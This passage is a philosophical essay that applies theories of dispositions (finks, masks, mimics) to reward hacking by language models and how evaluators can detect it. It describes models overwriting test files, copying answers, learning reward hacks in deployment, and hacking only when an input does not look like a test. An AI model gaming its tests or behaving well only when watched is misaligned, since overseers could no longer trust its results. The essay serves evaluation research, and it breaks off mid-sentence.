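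On the simple conditional analysis, a policy is disposed to hack if and only if it would hack if given a loophole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. It is attractive because it allows B to have the disposition while its test file is read-only, and because an evaluator can test for the disposition by making the file writable and watching whether B hacks.

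Everyday disposition terms such as "fragile" and "prone to reward hacking" don't specify a stimulus or a response. Before applying the analysis, we have to replace them with an explicit description, such as "disposed to overwrite the test file when that file is writable". We can then ask whether the conditional is true in exactly the cases where the description is. The counterexamples below are cases where the two differ, and they arise however carefully we describe the stimulus and the response.

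### Martin's electro-fink

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects any contact with a conductor and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. This wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so it is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead until a conductor touches it.

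The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. So the truth of the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for having the disposition.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) accepted the refutation and named the two cases. A disposition is finkish if it would vanish as soon as its stimulus arrived, and a thing finkishly lacks a disposition if the stimulus would make it acquire one. A fink is whatever causes either change.

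Martin warned that adding "other things being equal" would not repair the analysis, because the things that have to stay equal include the wire's dispositions, and the analysis would then define dispositions in terms of dispositions. Lewis considered holding the thing's whole internal character fixed instead, which avoids the circularity but holds too much fixed. A glass that underwent no internal change when struck could not bend or vibrate, so it could not break. Similarly, a neural network processes an input by computing new internal values, called activations, so if nothing inside it could change, it could not detect that a file was writable.

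Defenders of the simple analysis can also object to the timing. If the stimulus takes a moment to remove the disposition, then the stimulus and the disposition are both present for that moment, and the response should follow. If the removal takes no time, the example involves instantaneous causation, and our intuitions about such a strange case may be weak evidence. Lewis replied that many dispositions need time to produce their responses. He replaced Martin's machine with a fast circuit breaker, and took the response to be a current strong and sustained enough to electrocute someone. When a person touches the wire, current begins to flow, but the breaker opens before it can kill them. The wire was disposed to deliver a lethal current when the person touched it, and the example involves no instantaneous causation.

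Reward hacks by language models also often take several steps. When o3 copied the correct answer in METR's kernel task, it had to search the scoring program's memory before returning what it found. An intervention between those steps would have stopped the hack without having to act instantly. Lewis adds that the disposition to begin such a process isn't finkish, since the process does begin. An evaluator who recorded only completed hacks would therefore miss some finkish dispositions that they could notice by also recording attempts.

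Some finks might act before the stimulus arrives. Suppose a developer installs a patched model whenever an audit appears on the calendar, so the audit never tests the unpatched one. Lewis concedes that such a case doesn't clearly refute the simple analysis. A defender can hold fixed everything that has happened so far and suppose that a loophole turns up now, with no audit on the calendar. The unpatched model would then hack, so the conditional is true, as the analysis requires.

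### The sorcerer's glass

Another defence of the simple analysis is that a finkishly fragile glass has a compound disposition. The glass has something like fragility but is also disposed to lose it when struck, so on the whole the glass is not disposed to break.

Lewis answered with the example of a sorcerer who wants to protect a fragile glass that is internally identical to every other glass from the same production line. He does nothing to the glass beforehand, but he has resolved that if anyone ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it too tough to break. The glass would therefore not break if someone struck it, entirely because of the sorcerer.

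Lewis then argued from the premise that two things have the same dispositions if they are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature. An unprotected glass from the production line is disposed to break when struck, and is not disposed to lose its fragility. The same is true of the sorcerer's glass, because it is a duplicate of the unprotected one.

Developers can make the duplicate this argument calls for when the object is a trained policy, because a network's weights, unlike a glass, are routinely copied exactly. If an outside service keeps a model with a tendency to hack from doing so, the developer can run a copy without the service and see what it does.

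Not everyone accepts that duplicates share their dispositions. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek points out that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He concludes that the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to break when struck. He still calls it fragile, because he doubts that the philosophers' formula captures the ordinary meaning of "fragile". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example, in which a key seems to lose its disposition to open a certain front door when someone changes the lock. One reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and it still is. The encyclopedia nevertheless favors the view that duplicates can differ in their dispositions, and reports Sungho Choi's argument that this weakens Lewis's case against the simple analysis.

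These objections matter less to an evaluator than to the philosophers. An evaluator who agrees with Hájek can still ask what the copied weights would do without the protective service. If the developer plans to release the weights or run them in another product, the evaluator should ask this, whether or not the answer describes a disposition the protected model has now.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

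Lewis kept the conditional but tied it to the disposition's causal base, the property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass, this is presumably something about how its molecules hold together. The sorcerer's glass has the base now but would lose it if someone struck it. If someone struck the glass and it kept the base, it would break. Both conditionals can be true because the second concerns a more far-fetched situation than the first.

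On Lewis's final version, x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if x meets these conditions:

1. At t, x has some intrinsic property B.
2. There is some later time t′ such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r.
3. That cause would be "x-complete", meaning that it leaves out no property of x that the response requires.

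The requirement that x have B at t deals with the dead wire, which would acquire its base only on contact. The requirement that x keep B until t′ deals with the live wire and the sorcerer's glass, and t′ has to be late enough for the process to finish. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that the second requirement is justified independently of the counterexamples, since a property can help to cause a response only if the thing still has that property when the stimulus acts.

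Lewis argues that B must be intrinsic, using the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor peaceful. If B could be the property of having such a brother, the dangerous disposition would be Willie's, but Lewis thinks it plainly belongs to the brother. B must also cause the response, which rules out properties that merely happen to be present, such as the glass's colour.

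The third condition deals with partial bases. Suppose a glass has B but lacks another property, B′, and would break only if it had both. Striking the glass would give it B′. It would then break, partly because of B, so without the third condition it would count as fragile even before it was struck. The third condition rules this out because the breaking also requires B′, a property of the glass that B doesn't include.

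One base can also replace another. Suppose a glass is fragile because of B₁, but if someone struck it, it would lose B₁ and at once gain B₂, which is also a base for fragility. The simple analysis correctly counts the glass as fragile, because it would break if struck. But the breaking would not manifest the fragility it had before, because by then the glass would be fragile in a different way. It would therefore be wrong to explain the breaking by B₁.

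### Finks for trained policies

Lewis wrote about glasses, wires and viruses, so applying his clauses to a trained policy extends his analysis. The natural candidate for the causal base is whatever property of the weights makes the network produce a hack when its input contains a loophole.

An ordinary test doesn't change the network's weights, so the input can't act as a fink by adding a base to them or removing one. If a model has a base but behaves well because it detects the test, the detection blocks the response and leaves the base in place, which makes it a mask rather than a fink.

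A fink has to change the weights in response to the stimulus. Write θ for the weights before the test, π_θ for the policy they encode, and U for any procedure that updates them when the stimulus s arrives:

θ′ = U(θ, s).

Here, the installed model gains or loses the base, and it persists when its weights change, as the glass persists when the sorcerer toughens it. If the update comes early enough to affect the response, then under the simple analysis, whether the model has the disposition depends on what π_θ′ would do, because the model would have weights θ′ by then. Under Lewis's analysis, it depends on what π_θ would do if the model kept its original weights.

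| Kind of case | Original weights | Updated weights | Simple analysis | Lewis's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finkish disposition | Hack | Don't hack | Not disposed | Disposed |
| Finkish lack | Don't hack | Hack | Disposed | Not disposed |
| One base replaces another | Hack | Hack for a different reason | Disposed | Disposed |

Some developers update models while people are using them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned two reward hacks this way. The training process discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also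 learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward function.

Whether this kind of training acts as a fink depends on how long the stimulus lasts. If a conversation ends before the next update, it can't give Composer a habit of exploiting the flaw that shows up in that same conversation. But suppose the stimulus is a week of use under the flawed reward, which leaves time for up to 33 updates. A model without the habit on Monday might be exploiting the flaw by Friday. On the simple analysis, that model was already disposed on Monday to exploit the flaw when exposed to it for a week, but on Lewis's analysis it was not, because it did not yet have the causal basis. After Cursor's fix, a model that began the week with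 the habit could instead lose it through use.

### A patch that removes the base and a probe that creates it

Suppose policy B runs on a server with a security service. To hack, B has to open the test file, replace its contents, save it and run the tests. When B first opens a test file for writing, the service pauses the job, loads patched weights and lets the job continue. The patched model leaves test files alone and repairs the bug.

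By the simple analysis, the model was never disposed to overwrite the file, because it would not do so if the file were writable. Lewis's conditions give a different answer:

- Before the test, the weights have a property that makes the model overwrite writable test files.
- Let t′ be the moment when the tests finish. If the file were writable and the weights kept this property until t′, the model would overwrite the file because of it.
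- The hack would need nothing further from the weights.

So the model is disposed to hack, and the security service is a fink. A developer could confirm this by running a copy of the original weights with the service switched off. Someone who saw only the results from the server would mistakenly attribute the good behaviour to the model rather than to the service.

Now take policy A, which repairs the bug even when the file is writable. An evaluator worries that A might be hiding something and probes it by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a few hundred transcripts in which a model overwrites its tests. Afterward, A overwrites its tests too.

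If the whole probe counts as the stimulus, the simple analysis implies that A was disposed to hack all along. Lewis's analysis requires a base that A had before the probe. A could already edit files and knew what test files were for, and both contribute to the hack. But the hack also requires an inclination to use them on the tests, which in this example A acquired from the transcripts. A's earlier properties are only part of the cause, so they fail the third condition, just as B does in the glass that lacks B′. The probe does show that A was disposed to become a hacker if someone trained it on examples of hacking, which is probably true of most language models.

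The example assumes that the inclination came from the fine-tuning, but in practice an evaluator wouldn't know that. If A already had a tendency to overwrite tests and something else in the network suppressed it, the fine-tuning may only have removed the suppression. Evaluators face the same uncertainty when they fine-tune a model on synthetic documents to change what it believes about its grader. The model's behaviour afterwards doesn't show how much of the disposition's causal base was there before the fine-tuning.

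### The weights alone or the whole system

Lewis requires a disposition's causal base to be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition. That thing may be the weights alone or, as in Wahi's example, the weights with a particular prompt. A deployed agent usually has other parts too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's changeable parts as its language model, memory, tools and workflow, and allows an update after each task to alter any of them.

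Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback those actions had received, and gave them to seven language models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the action that had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memory, none of the models did anything unsafe.

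They also ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it every ten. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from this adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings. Its weights never changed. The collapse followed a single incident, but the mechanism is probably general. *TAME* (2026) notes that even harmless tasks contain shortcuts that score well, so a memory that keeps whatever succeeded will tend to fill up with them.

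If the weights are the bearer of the disposition, then the bearer did not change at round 60, since the weights were identical before and after. They were disposed throughout to copy a rewarded shortcut when their input included a record of one, and the memory only supplied that input. If the bearer is the whole agent, then its memory is one of its intrinsic properties, and the agent acquired a new disposition. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different tests. A developer who tested the weights with an empty memory would have found nothing wrong.

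Tools raise the same question, and here the weights can be in Willie's position. Suppose a model calls a tool named "run checks", and the person who wrote the tool made it delete any failing test, so the model's programs always pass. The weights don't have the disposition to delete tests, because its base is in the tool, but the system that includes the tool does. Lewis allows for this, since he is willing to ascribe dispositions to a system of two parts as well as to each part.

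Whether something is a fink can depend on the choice of bearer. Suppose an agent's memory software saves the warning "leave the tests alone" whenever the agent opens a test file for writing. The agent reads its memory before each step, so it sees the warning and stops. If the bearer is the weights, the warning is a mask, because it blocks the response but leaves their base intact. If the bearer is the whole agent, the base includes the absence of any such warning, which Lewis permits because he lets absences serve as causes. Saving the warning removes that part of the base, so the warning is a fink.

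This fink would be inside the bearer, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. Lewis thinks it is, and would say that the agent is disposed both to overwrite the tests and not to overwrite them, with the first disposition finkish. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject explanations of this kind for people who fail to follow a rule, because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent parts of the person. Tugby lists Choi among those who rule out internal finks and Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara among those who accept them. If Handfield and Bird are right, the agent with the warning software is not disposed to overwrite its tests. That seems reasonable for a product that always ships with the software, but it would mislead someone who planned to use the weights without it.

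For comparing training methods or deciding whether to release a model's weights, it is better to attribute the disposition to the weights and treat the prompt, memory and tools as part of the stimulus. For a service that customers will use as it stands, it is better to attribute the disposition to the whole system, because some fixes work only at that level. When Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat stored memories as references rather than rules, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, but the weights' disposition to copy rewarded shortcuts did not change.

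## Masks and mimics

A fragile glass packed in styrofoam would survive a knock that would otherwise break it. Philosophers call the packing a mask because it blocks the response without changing the disposition or its causal base inside the glass. The example comes from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. Bird uses the term "antidote" for something that breaks the causal chain between the stimulus and the response.

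Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference between masks and finks with a household fire that is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot. If a heat detector sets off a sprinkler that puts the fire out, the sprinkler is a fink because it removes the disposition. If the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace, the plates are a mask because the fire burns as fiercely as before but can't spread.

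A mimic makes a thing respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

Lewis's reformed analysis gets both cases wrong as it stands. On this analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would respond to the stimulus provided it kept its causal base for long enough. This handles finks, which work by changing the base. But the packed glass would keep its base and still not break, so it counts as not disposed to break when struck. The dish counts as disposed to break because it would keep the internal structure that makes the sound, and that structure and the blow would together cause the breaking. The Hater is a further cause, but Lewis's completeness condition covers only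 properties of the dish itself.

### More specific descriptions

Lewis thought these cases showed only that we had described the stimulus or the response too loosely. We could say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. In *Finkish Dispositions*, he suggests that this may be only a difference in "book-keeping", but he prefers the second, more specific description because people who talk of masks will want to use it too.

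He deals with the dish by describing the response more exactly. Fragile things mostly break by a certain direct process, which the dish would not undergo. But not every dispositional concept requires a direct process. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

Reward hacking resembles the virus in this respect. If a model passes its job to a second model because it expects the second model to overwrite the tests, the first model has indirectly exploited the loophole. But suppose the model submits a genuine attempt that fails, and an engineer edits the tests to make it pass. The model's output helped cause the false pass, as the dish's sound helped cause the breaking, but the engineer did the hacking. A definition of the manifestation therefore has to include some indirect routes to a false pass and exclude others.

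The more specific descriptions also have problems. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, repeats Stephen Mumford's point that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could list all the exclusions. Replacing the list with "under ideal conditions" would make too many things count as disposed to break when dropped, since even a sheet of paper would break under the ideal conditions for its breaking. Turyn adds that some masks only lower the probability or degree of the response. Bubble wrap might cut the chance that a glass breaks from 100% to 10%, or let it crack but not shatter. If the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description of the circumstances might not determine whether the glass breaks. Language models raise a similar difficulty in practice, because the same weights and input can produce a hack on one run and not on the next.

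### Defending the simple analysis

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use more specific descriptions to defend the simple conditional analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without its packing, and that the simple analysis gives the right answer for both descriptions. Choi similarly says that a dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck. The same defense works for finks, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each kind of case.

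*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that Choi has to exclude everything that interferes with fragility in order to define it, and that it is hard to say what these things have in common without using the concept of fragility. Gundersen appeals instead to what would happen in standard or sufficiently nearby environments, but he doesn't specify which environments those are. The same objection applies to an evaluator who says that a policy would hack "under standard conditions" without saying whether a standard prompt forbids hacking.

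The defence also conflicts with the idea that dispositions are intrinsic. An unpacked glass is disposed to break when struck, so if its packed duplicate isn't, two internally identical glasses have different dispositions. Choi and Gundersen can accept this, but it is awkward for Lewis because his case against the simple analysis relied on the premise that duplicates share their dispositions. The encyclopedia points out that his treatment of masks seems to undermine that premise.

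The more specific disposition avoids the conflict, because both glasses would break if someone struck them without their packing. Likewise, if a policy is disposed to overwrite a writable test file when no filter is running, every copy of its weights has that disposition, including copies that run behind a filter. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) retells Justin Fisher's example of a factory worker who wraps vases in foam because they are disposed to break when struck. A vandal who hits the wrapped vases concludes that they are not. Both are right, because the worker is talking about striking the vases unwrapped and the vandal about striking them wrapped.

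### Schlosser's revision

Schlosser keeps Lewis's causal base but changes the conditional. He asks whether the thing would respond if the stimulus, the base and the response were "otherwise independent", meaning that they depend on one another only in that the stimulus and the base would interact to bring about the response, and that this interaction might change or remove the base. Suppose a sorcerer would coat a glass the instant anyone struck it. The coating adds another connection between the blow and the outcome. Without that connection the glass would break, so it is fragile. An iron pot with a grenade attached would shatter when struck, but only because the blow would set off the grenade. Schlosser excludes this case by requiring the stimulus and the base to produce the response directly, so the pot isn't fragile.

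Schlosser's account depends on separating masks from missing background conditions, since he allows that a response may need certain conditions to be present. Wood won't burn in a vacuum, and he suggests treating oxygen as part of the stimulus for burning. But one could equally treat the absence of packing as part of the stimulus for breaking, which would bring back Lewis's strategy. Similarly, if a test file is read-only, we could say that the file permission masks a disposition to overwrite test files, or that a writable file is part of the stimulus. It isn't obvious from Schlosser's formula which description is right.

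Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, assesses a range of strategies and concludes that none saves Lewis's analysis from masks and mimics. Some fail, and the others threaten to make his amendments redundant. (She is not the Gundersen who defends the simple analysis.)

An evaluator can do useful work without a formula that covers every possible mask. They can list the safeguards they know about, report whether each one is in place, and rerun the policy without it, although they will still miss safeguards they don't know about.

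### Prohibitions, filters and recognised tests

Suppose a developer puts policy B, which overwrites writable test files, behind a filter that discards any edits to those files. If the manifestation is a changed test file, the filter is a mask, like the steel plates around the fire. If the manifestation is the command to change the file, the filter masks nothing, because B still issues it. This choice affects which log the developer needs, because a log of final files would show no hacking, whereas a log of discarded edits would show it every time. A filter that recognises only obvious edits would be a partial mask of the kind Turyn describes, and might let subtler hacks through.

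Packing protects a glass whatever the glass is like, but a prohibition in the prompt, such as "do not modify the tests", has no effect unless the weights make the policy follow such instructions. We can call the prohibition a mask on the disposition to overwrite writable files, or we can count it as part of the stimulus and say that the policy is disposed to hack only when nobody forbids it. As with the worker and the vandal, both descriptions can be true, and the developer should use the one that matches the prompts the policy will receive. A prohibition that lowers the hack rate, but not to zero, is at most a partial mask.

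With recognised tests, the evaluator may not know that any interference is taking place. Imagine a policy that overwrites writable test files except when its input looks like an evaluation. Here are two descriptions of it:

- It is disposed to hack when the file is writable, and recognising a test masks this disposition.
- It is disposed to hack when the file is writable and the input doesn't look like a test.

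The two descriptions fit exactly the same behaviour. On either one, a clean result in a test the policy recognised is very weak evidence about what it would do elsewhere, because either a mask was present (the first description) or the full stimulus never occurred (the second).

The network's internal workings might favour one description over the other. If the writable file always starts a process that leads towards overwriting, and a separate process stops it when the input looks like a test, then "mask" is a good description, because something interrupts a causal chain that has already begun. But suppose the policy estimates its chance of being caught and starts to hack only if the estimate is low. The apparent absence of an observer then helps to cause the hack, as the writable file does, so it is more natural to count that absence as part of the stimulus.

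The second description is safer when nobody knows the mechanism. Because recognition takes place within the policy, philosophers who deny that a thing can mask its own dispositions would reject the first description, but they could accept the second. The second also identifies what an evaluator can vary, which is how much the input looks like a test. Recognition may also be only a partial mask, since Claude Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut in some runs after being told in the prompt that it was in a benchmark.

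### Instructions to hack and lucky mistakes

Policy A repairs bugs even when the test file is writable. If a user tells it to overwrite the file so that the tests pass, it may well do so. The result looks exactly like B's hack, but it comes from a disposition to follow instructions, and it arguably isn't reward hacking, since the user asked for it. An evaluator can tell the two policies apart by removing the instruction and leaving the file writable. A then repairs the bug, while B still overwrites the file.

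Vaguer instructions are harder to classify. "Make the tests pass, whatever it takes" could mean that the user doesn't mind how the model fixes the program, or that the user doesn't care whether the program works. If a policy overwrites the tests only after such a prompt, we might call the prompt a mimic or say that the policy is disposed to hack under pressure. Reporting the result without quoting the prompt would be misleading.

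An incompetent answer that happens to pass is a different kind of mimic. For example, a program that crashes on an empty list can pass because the tests don't include one, but that gap may not have influenced how the policy wrote the program. To check, the evaluator could add an empty list to the tests, let the policy see them, and run it again. A policy that was exploiting the gap should now handle the empty list or look for another gap, while one that doesn't think about empty lists may make the same mistake and fail. This check works only if the policy can see the tests or learn what they contain, and it provides little evidence about whether past rewards helped make the mistake habitual.

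### Training against hacking

Suppose a developer trains policy B with a penalty each time it overwrites a test file, and the result is policy C, which repairs the bug even when the file is writable. This training has already changed the weights that carried the disposition, unlike an outside mask such as a filter, or a fink that waits for a test to begin. The causal base might be gone, weaker, or intact but blocked by something new in the network.

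A toy model shows how these possibilities can produce the same behaviour. Let d be the pull towards overwriting that a writable file creates, m the inhibition that training has added, and r the pull towards repairing the bug. The policy overwrites the file if

d − m > r.

Let r be 3 for an ordinary bug and 1 for a very hard one. Before the training, d is 5 and m is 0, so the policy overwrites the file in both cases. The numbers after training are also invented:

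| Base after training | d | m | Ordinary bug | Very hard bug | Ordinary bug, inhibition removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | 0 | 0 | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs |
| Weakened | 2 | 0 | Repairs | Overwrites | Repairs |
| Blocked | 5 | 4.5 | Repairs | Repairs | Overwrites |

Tests on ordinary bugs can't distinguish the three. Very hard bugs reveal the weakened base, but only removing the inhibition reveals the blocked one. A real network may have no separate parts for d and m, and then it may be unclear whether its base is weakened or blocked.

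Philosophers disagree about whether C is still disposed to hack if the base is blocked. Handfield and Bird argue that it isn't. In their version of the sorcerer's glass, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it an internal property that would make it lose its fragile structure if struck. They think this glass is not fragile. They also compare Joon, who is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, with Jim, whose body makes its own. The added lactase masks Joon's intolerance, but nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant and masks it from within. On their view, a filter likewise only masks a policy's disposition to hack, while successful training removes it.

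They allow one possible exception, from Michael Fara. Drinking milk before eating lemons may mask a person's disposition to get a stomach ache, but an operation that permanently changed the digestive tract would remove the disposition. How permanent a change made by training is depends on what happens to the weights. A company can treat the change as permanent if it serves a fixed model, but not if it publishes the weights, because users may fine-tune them.

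Randolph Clarke accepts that finks and masks can be internal. As Kittle reports, one of his examples is a strong man with an internal property that would sap his strength whenever he touched something heavy. Until he touches something heavy, his muscles are like those of other strong men, so Clarke says he is strong. By the same reasoning, if the network still contains what made B overwrite files, C is still disposed to overwrite them.

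Choi replies that this reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but it quickly forms a layer of oxide that protects it. We would have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust but masks its own disposition. We could even treat a rectangular brick as a sphere whose outer parts stop it from rolling.

The brick has a close parallel in trained networks. Write θ_B for B's weights and θ_C for C's. The training made the change

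Δ = θ_C − θ_B,

and subtracting Δ from θ_C gives back policy B exactly. It is tempting to conclude that B's disposition is still inside C, with Δ as its mask. But the subtraction works whatever the training did, even if it destroyed the causal base completely. It shows what C came from, and says nothing about what C now contains.

Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, offers a stricter test. He imagines a robot, Batfink, that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, and has a device that disconnects its battery at the first touch. He follows Lauren Ashwell in asking why the robot would need the device if it weren't disposed to electrocute people. A sceptic can answer that the robot would acquire the disposition if someone took the device out. Tugby replies that taking it out adds nothing to the robot, so it is hard to see where a new disposition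 would come from. He concludes that a thing has an internally blocked disposition if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition.
2. Someone could remove the block without adding anything else to the thing.

The brick fails the first condition because it has no spherical part in the ordinary sense, and aluminium fails the second because it would have to be turned into another substance to stop protecting itself. For C to pass, a researcher would have to find a part of the network that still pushes it towards overwriting, and a separate part that blocks the push and can be switched off. Fine-tuning C on examples of hacking would not be enough. Tugby borrows Sydney Shoemaker's example of a knife-shaped piece of butter, which could cut wood if it were turned into steel but is not disposed to cut it while it is butter.

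Tugby's second condition is hard to apply to weights, because they are only numbers. Raising one weight from −2 to 0 might remove an inhibition, and raising another from 0 to 2 might add a new push. Both changes add 2, so a researcher would have to know what each weight does before calling one change a removal and the other an addition. Tugby also assumes that an absence can't help to ground a disposition, whereas Lewis allows absences to be causes. Someone who agrees with Lewis can say that removing the device gives the robot something new, the lack of a device.

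Denying internal masks also has a drawback. Suppose an outside program switches off C's inhibition whenever C runs on one particular server, so that C would overwrite files there and nowhere else. If an effective internal block means that C lacks the disposition, then C seems to have the disposition only on that server, although its weights are the same everywhere. Ashwell uses cases like this to argue that anyone who thinks ordinary dispositions are intrinsic should accept internal masks. Handfield and Bird could reply that the weights and the outside program together form a different object.

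Accepting internal masks raises what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. If C is disposed both to overwrite the file and to leave it alone, we need a reason to treat one of these dispositions as what the policy is really like. Choi instead asks for a principled way to tell plausible internal masks from absurd ones like aluminium's. Kittle proposes that it is absurd to ascribe two opposite dispositions to a thing if they apply in the same circumstances and both produce their responses reliably. By this test, if C leaves the file alone in nearly every case that the claim covers, it is absurd to say that C also has an equally reliable disposition to overwrite it in the same cases.

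Further training might partly undo the penalty training. In the toy model, halving the inhibition changes d − m from 0.5 to 2.75 for the blocked base, so hacking would return on very hard bugs before it returned on ordinary ones. Clarke and Tugby would say that this hacking manifests a disposition C had all along. Choi would say that C has acquired the disposition, and Handfield and Bird would agree if the block was relatively permanent. Both sides can make the same forecast of C's behaviour, so the return of hacking would not settle their dispute.

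A rebound can still help show what happened to the base. If the base is gone, a little training on ordinary tasks should not bring the hacking back, and C should need about as many examples of hacking to learn it as policy A did. If the base is blocked, hacking might return quickly and without any examples, perhaps in the same form as before. A quick return after examples is weaker evidence that the base was blocked, because penalty training could have destroyed the inclination to overwrite tests but left most of the skills needed to do so.

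## How often and under how many conditions: dispositions by degree

A language model samples its output at random, so it can exploit a loophole on one run and not on the next. How often it does so can also vary greatly between tasks, as METR found with o3. It is therefore too crude to say only that such a model would or would not hack if it had a loophole. Several philosophers have argued that dispositions come in degrees, and their proposals lead to a formula for how strongly a policy is disposed to hack.

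### Dispositions that might not show themselves

Hájek calls a disposition minkish if a thing has it but might not display it when the stimulus arrives. Suppose a glass has a 90% chance of breaking whenever someone strikes it. It might survive a blow, so it is false that it *would* break if struck, yet it is plainly fragile. A second glass might be certain to break unless struck at one unusually strong spot. Changing the conditional to "it would probably break" works for the first glass but not the second, because a blow to the strong spot would probably leave it whole. Policies can be minkish in both ways. One might hack on 90% of runs from a single prompt, and another might exploit every loophole of one kind and none of another kind.

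Lewis's analysis has trouble here too. Suppose someone strikes the chancy glass and, by luck, it doesn't break. Then no property of the glass joined with the blow to cause a breaking, so on Lewis's analysis the glass was not disposed to break. Yet it seems that the glass was disposed to break and survived only by luck.

The main objection to Hájek comes from conditional excluded middle, a principle that Robert Stalnaker defends. On this principle, either the glass would break if someone struck it or it would not, even if nobody can find out which. The conditional could then be true of a chancy glass that nobody strikes. Hájek replies that the lucky glass is still a counterexample, because someone did strike it and it did not break.

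The objection has some force for language models, because the software that picks their outputs often uses a pseudo-random generator whose starting number, the seed, determines every choice. Once the seed is set, there can be a fact about whether the next run will contain a hack. But the policy consists of the probabilities and doesn't include the seed, so a policy that hacks under 90% of seeds is still disposed to hack when an evaluator happens to use one of the other 10%.

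Choi, by contrast, counts it as an advantage of the simple analysis that anything disposed to break when struck must break when struck. Hájek answers that hardly anything would then have a disposition, since quantum mechanics probably gives almost any object a tiny chance of behaving oddly. He also allows dispositions that usually don't manifest. Rattlesnakes may be disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, at least when we compare them with more docile snakes.

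### Habits and their exceptions

Everyday statements about habits allow for exceptions. "Peter sings when he's in the shower" can be true even if Peter sometimes showers in silence. Michael Fara, in *Dispositions and habituals* (2005), uses such statements, called habituals, to analyse dispositions. On his analysis, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. The habitual "wood burns when heated" is true even though heated wood doesn't burn in a vacuum chamber.

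It is difficult to say which exceptions are permissible. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, argues that Fara's account of habituals turns his analysis into a version of "other things being equal, it would M if C". Martin had already rejected that kind of analysis as circular. Fara could treat habituals as basic and give no account of their exceptions, but then masks are counterexamples to his analysis. Suppose Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home from work, but her roommates confiscate her cigarettes every time. She doesn't smoke when she gets home, so on Fara's analysis she lacks the disposition.

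If an evaluator reports that a model "games its tests when the task is hard", and 90 clean runs out of 100 can all count as permissible exceptions, it is similarly hard to see what record would refute the report. The report also gives no frequency, so it cannot help anyone choose between two models that both game their tests.

### A suitable proportion of cases

*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) makes comparisons central to its case against conditional analyses. One glass can be more fragile than another, and one policy can be more prone to hacking than another. But a conditional is either true or false, so if each disposition corresponded to a single conditional, dispositions would not have degrees.

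Counting the nearby situations in which each glass would break does not work as a way for a conditional analysis to recover degrees of fragility. Van Rooij and Schulz (2021) explain why in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, where they consider a proposal of this kind. If the tougher of two fragile glasses would survive in some of the nearest situations, it is false that it would break, so the analysis would not count it as fragile at all.

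Manley and Wasserman also argue against describing the stimulus more exactly, the strategy Lewis and Choi used to deal with masks. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, recounts their example of a very sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. If it lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. If we define fragility by one exactly specified drop, including the height and the hardness of the floor, and that drop happens to be the one that breaks the block, then the block absurdly counts as fragile. A delicate crystal glass could survive one exact drop but break in all the others. So a fragile thing need not satisfy every precise conditional, and satisfying one is not enough to make a thing fragile.

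Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that:

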